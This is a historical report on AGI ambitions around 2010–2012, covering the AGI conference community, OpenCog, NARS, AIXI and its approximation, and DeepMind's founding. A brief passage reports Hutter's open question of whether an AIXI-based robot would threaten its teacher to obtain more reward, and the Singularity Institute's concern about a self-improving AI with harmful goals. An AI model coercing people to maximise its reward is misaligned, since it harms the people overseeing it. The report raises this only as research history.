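# AGI ambitions in 2010–2012 and what the deep learning breakthrough did to forecasts of human-level AI

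## Where did AI research stand in 2010, and what did "human-level AI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Nobody had built one in 2010, and few AI researchers were trying to. Most worked on narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Between 2010 and 2012, a few people said openly that general intelligence was their goal. In autumn 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and changed the methods most of the field used.

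AlexNet was a narrow system that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Whether its success should have changed anyone's forecast of human-level AI depends on what people expected beforehand and what they meant by the term. This report uses "human-level AI" as a general name for the AI whose arrival such forecasts try to date.

### Narrow and general AI

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used two IBM machines to illustrate the difference between narrow and general AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two all-time champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in early 2011, yet it fumbled a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier would have got right. Moving Watson's technology to insurance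 or call-centre work would have taken more reprogramming, and people would have had to score the new data by hand. On this view, a machine's generality depends mainly on how much engineers must redo when its task changes, and little on how well it performs that task. The first item on the paper's list of requirements for an AGI is that it can take on new tasks without reprogramming.

The term "AGI" was still fairly new in 2010. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss with coining it in 2002 for the title of a book, although *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" that Gubrud published in 1997. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the book and a conference series that followed it from 2006 gradually made the term familiar. Around 2010, "AGI" therefore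 referred both to a kind of machine and to a small research community that wanted to build it.

### Why most researchers avoided the general aim

The founders of AI in the 1950s had also wanted general intelligence. The Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that by 2012 this vision had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most AI research, and that only a small minority thought the time had come to pursue it directly. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a poll of experts they ran in 2012 and 2013.

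Part of the reason was a record of failed promises. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the original statements. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Some accounts of these early predictions are exaggerated. A 1970 magazine article reported that Minsky had promised average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Muehlhauser's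 impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from these failures.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI funding and interest did not collapse in the 1970s, although popular histories place the first of two such "AI winters" in that decade. A critical British report and new limits on American military funding hurt a few prominent laboratories after 1973, but membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978.

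The later collapse was real, and it followed a boom in the 1980s, when companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have drawn out of human specialists. The computer maker DEC claimed that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other firms could afford that, and the market collapsed. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a slump of two decades. In 2010 English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products. If he is right, the crash damaged AI's reputation but did not test the ambition to build general AI.

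AI researchers had scaled back their claims well before 2010. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991, in a passage that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Brooks saw instead a retreat into specialised subproblems. In 2006 the magazine *Skeptic* ran Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry* under a subtitle that called the quest futile. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network researcher, recalled in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that by the mid-2000s the dream of human-level machines "had almost disappeared in the scientific community". Bengio had helped to end that period and had some reason to make it sound bleak. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the goal of human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers to the field for its first sixty years. Both accounts can be true, since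 people may have entered AI with that goal and then learned to leave it out of their grant applications.

Attendance at AI conferences had recovered by the early 2010s and was now spread over about a dozen specialised meetings. The field as a whole was not dying, but the claim to be building a mind had low standing.

### Neural networks and the rival method

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

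output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, or connection strengths between units, and b is a constant. Learning consists of adjusting the weights and b.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses handwritten digits as his example in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and gives out ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first answers are worthless. Suppose it sees a handwritten 2 and gives "2" a probability of only 0.1. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and then moves that weight a little in the helpful direction:

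new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the error changes with the weight)

The network's answers improve over thousands or millions of examples. Researchers then test it on images it was not trained on, because a network that had only memorised its examples would be useless.

The difficulty lies in the middle layers, where a small change to one weight affects everything after it. Backpropagation solves this by working from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the rates of change in each layer from those in the layer after it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the technique in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier. Deep learning means training networks with many layers this way, so that they learn useful features of the data by themselves.

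By then, neural networks had already fallen from favour once. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and readers thought this criticism applied to all neural networks. "It didn't actually say that," Hinton later told Communications of the ACM, "but that's how the community interpreted the book." Backpropagation revived interest, and by the mid-1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. But the networks could not handle larger and more complex images, and attempts to train more than two or three layers often failed.

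Many researchers thought the cause was local minima. Training changes a network in small steps that reduce its error, and it may stop at a point where no small step helps, even though a much better solution exists. Such a point is called a local minimum. Bengio reported in 2016 that most local minima in large networks are almost as good as the best solution, so the fear was largely misplaced. But that finding was only about a year old when he wrote, and in 2010 the objection seemed reasonable.

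The standard method in computer vision had two stages, and only the second involved learning. First, researchers designed features by hand, writing a program that turned each image into a list of measurements they thought informative, such as how many edges ran in each direction in each patch of the picture. A classifier then learned from labelled examples which lists of measurements belonged to which category. Looking back on several decades of pattern recognition, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio stressed how much engineering and specialist knowledge the first stage demanded.

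A popular classifier was the support vector machine. It treats each list of measurements as a point in space and looks for the boundary between two categories that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Training can't get stuck on a boundary that is merely better than similar ones, so a computer can reliably find the best boundary for the features it has. But if the measurements leave out the detail that separates two breeds of dog, no classifier can recover it, whereas a deep network learns the measurements and the classification together. In 2010 this weakness was hard to see in the results. Entries built on support vector machines won the ImageNet challenge, which AlexNet would later enter, in both 2010 and 2011.

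The reputation of neural networks sank as a result. A computer-vision researcher who counted himself among the sceptics recalled in Communications of the ACM an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Bengio remembered having trouble publishing such work and even persuading graduate students to take it up. Both accounts date from after neural networks had succeeded, and may exaggerate the earlier resistance. Müller and Bostrom's poll provides some evidence that the approach was better regarded. About 40% of respondents included artificial neural networks among the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level performance, against 48% for cognitive science, the most popular choice. But respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the poll began in November 2012, just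 after AlexNet's win.

Neural network researchers also mostly avoided the label "AI" and called their subject machine learning. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few accepted. A poll of "AI experts" from those years could therefore easily miss the people closest to the deep learning breakthrough.

### What counted as human-level

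Surveys about human-level AI often define it quite differently. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) catalogues these polls and gives the exact wording of each. For a poll at a 2009 AGI conference, it uses the milestone of passing the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough for a human judge to mistake it for a person. This milestone is loose, since some people think it requires only ordinary conversation. A series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 defined human-level AI as roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which could arrive well before a machine able to do everything else. A large 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers set a much higher bar by requiring machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

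Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and expected some experts to resist it. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most professions" is also ambiguous, because it could mean more than half of the occupations on a list or the occupations in which most people work. A machine might meet one standard long before the other.

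The definition of human-level AI used in a survey can shift forecasts by years, even among the same respondents. The 21 people polled at the 2009 conference expected a machine to pass the Turing test about ten years after one passed a third-grade school exam. A ten-year difference between two surveys may therefore reflect only their definitions, so finding out whether AlexNet changed minds requires comparing those definitions first.

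### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. In the more careful surveys, respondents give probabilities, because a single year would not show how unsure they are. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

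Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a 50% chance by 2045 (her "50% date") and a 90% chance by 2090. That means a 40% chance of arrival between 2025 and 2045, another 40% between 2045 and 2090, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2090 or never.

Surveys usually summarise a group's answers with the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people give 50% dates of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2076. If the last person says 3000 instead of 2200, the mean rises to 2236 but the median doesn't change. In real surveys, answers centuries away also raise the mean, because nobody can offset them by naming a year in the past. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

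Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. If the fifth person in the example answers "never" and is dropped, the median of the remaining four falls to 2040, so excluding the most sceptical answer makes the group look more optimistic. The effect was probably small for their 50% dates, where 4% of respondents answered "never", but for the 90% dates over 16% did.

A median also doesn't show how much forecasters agree. In the example, two of the five people expected even odds by 2035 and two others not before 2070, so "experts expect it in 2045" would describe only one of them. If a forecast date passes without human-level AI, that alone doesn't show the forecaster was wrong. Someone who gave a 10% chance by 2025 also gave a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then.

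## Which researchers openly called their work artificial general intelligence?

Researchers who called their work artificial general intelligence held a workshop in 2006 and an annual conference from 2008. The fifth conference, AGI-12, took place in Oxford in December 2012. The organisers' announcement on PhilEvents, *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012), described the series as the only major one devoted wholly to building machines with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI companies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, had helped organise the conferences from the start.

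The AGI research community was small but had some contact with the rest of the field. Reviewers chose 34 full papers from 80 submissions for the Oxford proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), according to the publisher's description. Google hosted the 2011 meeting, and Peter Norvig, its director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave opening remarks, according to the schedule of the AGI Conference (2011). The organisers scheduled the 2013 conference in Beijing just before a large conference on AI in general there, and suggested in Logic List's *AGI 2013* (2012) that people attend both on one trip.

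### The 2012 roadmap

The community's main joint document came out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Adams and eleven colleagues published it in *AI Magazine* in spring 2012. They wanted to map the route to human-level AI but had no agreed starting point or destination. They took a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, who had proposed a machine that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. They based the route on child development. One axis of their map follows Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from their culture.

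Adams and colleagues placed test scenarios on this map. A machine might attend preschool as a robot or virtual-world character, work through a school reading curriculum, or join a high-school class. In the coffee test, a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste. In the video-game test, a program receives only picture, sound and score, and must learn a wide range of games, including some its developers have never seen. They thought even Pong, a simple 1970s tennis game, might be too hard to start with.

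They also suggested a rough scale based on 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. A system that did well on tasks covering 25% of these areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress, and 50% would be very substantial progress. At 90%, its builders could claim to have almost achieved AGI. They admitted that the scale was not precise.

The roadmap left open the order in which a machine should acquire these abilities, because the members disagreed about it. Researchers who worked on logic usually began with language and inference, whereas those in developmental robotics and deep learning wanted to start with perception. The roadmap presents deep learning as one of many approaches to AGI, with no sign that the members expected it to pull ahead of the others within the year.

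### OpenCog

Adams and colleagues wrote that there were "nearly as many different AGI architectures as there are researchers". Goertzel's was OpenCog, an open-source project he started in 2008 with the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in California. He made some of the boldest public claims of the period. Around 2010, a roadmap on the project's website put "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021.

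OpenCog consists of several different programs that share one store of knowledge. The store is a network of concepts and relations, and its entries carry numbers for how probable a statement is and how much evidence supports it. One program draws probabilistic inferences from these entries, another evolves small programs through variation and selection, and a third turns English sentences into relations that the others can use. Other numbers mark which entries deserve attention, since the system can't work on everything at once. Goertzel hypothesized that each method would help where another got stuck, which he called cognitive synergy. For example, if logical inference faced too many possible next steps, patterns found by the program-evolving method could narrow them down.

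The working system was far more modest. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists a partnership on game AI with Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and much of the effort in these years went into game characters. OpenCog's *Roadmap* (2011) set a July 2011 milestone titled "Learning, Reasoning, Language and Emotion in a Game World", with a planned demonstration of a single character learning in a simple world of blocks. Another roadmap, Goertzel and Yu's *From here to AGI*, conceded that complex systems of this kind were still only partly built and had not been adequately tested. The block world was therefore weak evidence for or against the combination of methods.

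### NARS

Wang thought combining methods was a mistake and looked for a single principle. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and computing resources. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a logic for a machine working under those limits. It has no permanently certain axioms, so later experience can revise any statement it contains.

Each statement in NARS has two numbers, which come from counts of evidence:

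frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the amount of relevant evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement. The 1 is a constant that a designer can change. Suppose the system has observed four ravens and three were black. "Ravens are black" then has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After forty ravens, thirty of them black, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence has risen to about 0.98, so another raven that isn't black will lower the frequency much less.

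The rules of inference calculate these numbers for each conclusion from those of its premises. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black", NARS may infer that birds are black, but with a confidence below one half, because one kind of bird is weak evidence. Because time is also limited, the program works on the statements with the highest priority, returns the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later.

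Wang claimed that learning, planning and perception would all turn out to be uses of this one logic. By 2012 he had a running program and a carefully worked-out theory, but the demonstrations were mostly small reasoning problems written in the system's own formal language. They did not show whether the logic could handle the volume of raw data from a camera.

### AIXI, the perfect agent on paper

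Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University, asked what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation, and hoped to derive practical programs from the answer. He called this agent AIXI and argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and gets back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's life ends after cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

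aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each "max" or Σ contain what it ranges over. The last sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Hutter assumes that the world behaves like some computer program q, and that the agent doesn't know which one. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is q's output if the agent takes those actions. The last sum therefore includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular imagined future. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each additional bit halves its weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Hutter built in Occam's razor by giving simpler explanations more weight while still counting every explanation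 that fits the facts.

The square bracket holds the total reward in the imagined future. The alternating "max" and Σ search all possible futures. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, using the weights, and each "max" then selects the agent's best available action. Chess programs search in a similar way, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

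For example, an AIXI agent might have two buttons, one cycle left, and only two programs that fit its history. In the first program, which is 3 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. The second program is 5 bits long and swaps the rewards. The first has a weight of 1/8 and the second 1/32, so AIXI presses left. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that don't fit its history. If it had more cycles left, a left press that gave no reward would rule out the first program, and AIXI would press right from then on.

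No computer can carry out the full calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the output in question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these, so a computer can never confirm that it has found every program that belongs in the sum. If it keeps testing programs, its estimate will rise towards the true value, but it can't determine how close the estimate is. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. He had also devised a version with limits on program length and running time, which a computer could in principle run, but it was still far too slow to be practical.

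Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. An agent that starts with knowledge about our environment could still do much better there than AIXI. For example, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from scratch, even though Google's driving software would do worse at everything unrelated to driving.

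### What an approximation of AIXI could learn

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) presented the first practical approximation of AIXI, which critics had for years been able to dismiss as pure theory. It replaced both halves of the formula with approximations that a workstation could compute.

The first half is planning. In one of their mazes the agent has four actions and 16 observations, so an exhaustive search eight steps ahead would cover about 280 trillion sequences, even without counting the rewards. Their program instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures, mostly along the branches that have looked promising so far. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, had recently transformed computer Go.

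The second half is learning, for which Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all possible programs with a much smaller family of models taken from data compression. Each model predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, up to a fixed limit of between 32 and 96 in their tests. The method combines the predictions of all the models. Like AIXI, it gives simpler models more weight at first and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, but using the smaller family loses most of AIXI's generality.

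Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. On eight small ones it came close to the best possible play, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs. The table gives their reported results for five of these. A cycle is one move, not one game.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
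| Rock, paper, scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Choosing between two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Some of these results are weaker than they sound. The opponent in noughts and crosses moved at random. The poker game used only three cards, and the agent needed five million moves to reach the best achievable result against its opponent's strategy, 1/18 of a chip per round.

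The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the player can't see the whole maze. The agent received 16 bits at a time, describing adjacent walls, ghosts in its line of sight and nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them edible. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

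Hutter wrote in 2012 that a single agent could now adapt to a diverse range of environments without any knowledge of the domain, and that this gave new hope for AGI. The claim is fair in that the team didn't give the agent the rules of the games. But they chose its memory length, planning depth and rate of random exploration separately for each problem, so people still did some of the adapting.

Veness and colleagues acknowledged a more serious limit. Their models needed far too much experience when a good prediction depended on a lot of context. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real sound or images, since a photograph contains far more than 16 bits. Two years later, AlexNet succeeded with images, the kind of data this route to general intelligence couldn't yet handle.

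### A formula for intelligence

Hutter and his former student Shane Legg also turned the theory behind AIXI into a measure. Their informal definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of an agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simpler environments count for more.

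Deep Blue gets a very low score. It plays chess superbly, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in any other environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure grew out of the equations for AIXI.

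Like AIXI, the score cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the search for general AI would have no reliable way to measure progress. By then Legg listed his affiliation as DeepMind Technologies, a new London company.

The weights are the most disputable part. K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits alters an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter replied that the difference is small for any reasonable language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal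 to Occam's razor that produces the weights. Adams and colleagues made the more practical objection that even an agreed formula for general intelligence would not establish what counts as human-level, because people are good at the kinds of environment they grow up in, and nobody knew how to describe those formally.

### Schmidhuber's curious and self-improving machines

Hutter had developed AIXI at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber was a director. Schmidhuber often said that he had wanted since his teens to build a machine smarter than himself and then retire. He pursued that goal through several lines of research.

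One was curiosity. An agent that learns only from outside rewards has little to go on when these are rare, and the AIXI approximation had to make random moves to find out about its surroundings. Schmidhuber proposed an extra, internal reward for learning itself:

curiosity reward = bits needed to encode past experience before learning − bits needed after

If an agent needs 1,000 bits to store its observations and then discovers a regularity that lets it store them in 900, it earns a reward of 100. It earns nothing from looking at a blank wall, because there is nothing left to learn about it, or at random static, because static can't be compressed. The agent should therefore seek out whatever it can currently learn most about. Schmidhuber thought the same principle explained science, art and humour in people.

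Schmidhuber also worked on programs that improve programs. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver tries out candidate programs, gives more running time to the more likely ones and reuses solutions to earlier problems. Hutter credits it as the first practical implementation of this kind of universal search, and it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. In the more radical Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, a program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, once it proves mathematically that the change will increase its expected reward. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for anything of practical interest, and nobody had built a full Gödel machine by 2012. His laboratory had much more success in those years with narrower work on deep neural networks for recognising patterns.

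### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence also expected AGI, but by 2010 it wasn't trying to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to create such a machine, then came to believe that doing so without a theory of how to make it safe could be fatal. He thought a machine able to improve its own design might become far more capable than people, and that its goals would not be good for people unless someone had worked out in advance how to make them good. The institute called this problem "Friendly AI" and wanted to solve it first.

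The Singularity Institute stayed close to the people building AGI systems. It had helped launch OpenCog and had given an award for the work on the universal intelligence measure. But in an October 2010 blog post, Goertzel rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end in human extinction. He expected people to learn how to make such systems safe largely by building early ones and studying them.

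Researchers outside the institute also raised concerns about risk. Hutter's 2012 article lists open questions about a robot with an AIXI brain, including whether it would threaten its teacher to get more reward and whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or a killer. The second part of that year's Oxford meeting covered the impacts and risks of AGI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute organised it with a programme at the Oxford Martin School (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2012).

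### The case against the AGI community, and its reply

Most AI researchers ignored the AGI community rather than arguing with it. Hutter complained that machine-learning researchers mostly had no interest in general intelligence, except for those in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The main objection was that the community had few results and no agreed benchmark, so an outsider could not tell whether any of the programmes was getting closer to its goal. Its members had conceded much of this in print. Adams and colleagues called the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest impediment to progress. The choice of test also remained subjective. A year after the roadmap, *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, offered a choice between making coffee, earning a university degree and holding an ordinary job.

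The community argued that the available benchmarks measured the wrong thing. A contest rewards the system best suited to winning it, and Deep Blue and Watson had shown how little of such a system carries over to anything else. Adams and colleagues doubted that any competition could cover their whole roadmap, because the organisers would have to decide which abilities came first, and that would favour some approaches over others. They also worried that a long list of tasks would encourage people to bundle together a separate narrow program for each. On the lack of results, Hutter argued that earlier attempts had failed only because researchers had used the wrong approach or had too little computing power, and that nobody had a convincing argument against AGI.

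The point about narrow contests was a good one, but without such contests, AGI researchers with rival designs had no way to settle whose was better. Researchers in computer vision, by contrast, could see each year whether their error rate had fallen. Hutter's answer about computing power was harder to dismiss, though researchers could have used it equally well to defend almost any failed programme.

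Video games were the most promising common ground. The roadmap included them as a test of general learning, and Hutter reached the same idea from his success with Pacman. He wrote in February 2012 that there were hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s, and that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn them all by trial and error. He thought a variant of the AIXI approximation could probably do it.

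## Which new companies and neural network laboratories also aimed at general intelligence?

Shane Legg, Hutter's former student, also saw video games as a test of general learning. In 2011 an interviewer asked him what milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years. He found the question difficult, but said a machine would be getting close when it could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it saw and heard, and apply its understanding of one game to another. By then he was trying to build such a machine at DeepMind, the London company he had founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

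### The founding of DeepMind

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a successful computer game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He and Legg were researchers at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Suleyman had no background in AI research and had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims.

The best evidence of what DeepMind's founders wanted in 2010 is an interview Hassabis gave that August to the Kurzweil Library, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI in his games to AGI, and thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to find the brain's algorithms, such as the one that lets a person see an image and then think about what it shows. Machine learning had no good way to get from raw perception to an abstract idea like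 "city". His group was using brain scans and single-cell recordings to look for these algorithms, and planned to build them into an AGI system.

Hassabis did not want to copy the brain's wiring, because silicon has different limits from living tissue and a computer might carry out the same algorithm in a completely different way. He thought projects to simulate the brain in detail, such as IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain, were at least 50 years away from AGI. His example of a good brain-inspired algorithm was HMAX, a vision program by Tomaso Poggio at MIT, which he considered the state of the art, and he did not mention deep learning.

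Two days later Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a list of recordings on the forum LessWrong, gives the title of his talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on universal measures of intelligence and joined Goertzel and Yudkowsky on a panel about narrow and general intelligence. DeepMind's founders were therefore open about their aim, at least with an audience that already took it seriously.

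In a 2009 blog post, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for what looked to him, from outside, like a bet on one centrally coordinated and provably correct design. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background and concentrate on safety once a team made serious progress. DeepMind's founders instead put their investors' money into a single team of their own.

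Most of what the public knows about that money comes from later retellings. *The Infinity Machine*, by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026), is a history of DeepMind based on long interviews with Hassabis. At a Council on Foreign Relations launch event for the book, Mallaby said that Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, a serious chess player, at the Summit. Hassabis began by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and waited until the next day to discuss his company. In Mallaby's account, Thiel paid $2 million for half of DeepMind, which would value the company at about $4 million. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, places the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's home and gives the sum as about $2.25 million. The same article reports Hassabis saying that he had prepared for the meeting for a year.

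*Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, adds that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. If so, Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AGI, helped a company that meant to build it get funding. Accounts often name the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn alongside Thiel as an early backer. But in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn objected that his fund had joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

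Thiel's reasons are some evidence of how odd the venture looked. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the same book, he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he had declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre to think of an AGI company as "too mainstream" in 2012. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Thiel's partners objected that DeepMind had no product.

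### Legg's plan for a brain-like AGI

In late December, some months before the company was founded, Legg (2009) published a more technical plan than the one in Hassabis's interview. In the blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he reviewed his predictions about AI and explained how he thought someone might build an AGI.

Legg began with computing power, which he thought was unlikely to remain the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. A desktop machine with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10¹³, and he had read that weaker versions of these cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks, a kind of neural network, about a hundredfold. When a reader pointed out that the brain runs on only 30 watts, Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. A hundred cores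 running at a tenth of the speed would use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times as much work, if the task can be split between them. Graphics cards were moving toward many slower cores, and he thought the brain used little energy for the same reason, because its neurons are slow and massively parallel.

That left the algorithms. Legg thought neuroscience was revealing "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a system for learning from rewards underneath and a hierarchy for perception and action above it. Researchers understood the reward system much better. He described it as a form of temporal difference learning, in which an agent learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. In its simplest form:

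surprise = reward + value of the next situation − value of the current situation

new value = old value + (step size × surprise)

The "value" of a situation is the total reward the agent expects from then on. Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, and the step size is 0.5. At first the tone has a value of 0, so the juice causes a surprise of 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the surprise is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. Eventually the juice causes no surprise, because the tone already predicts it. The tone, which comes without warning, now causes the surprise. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the surprise is −1.

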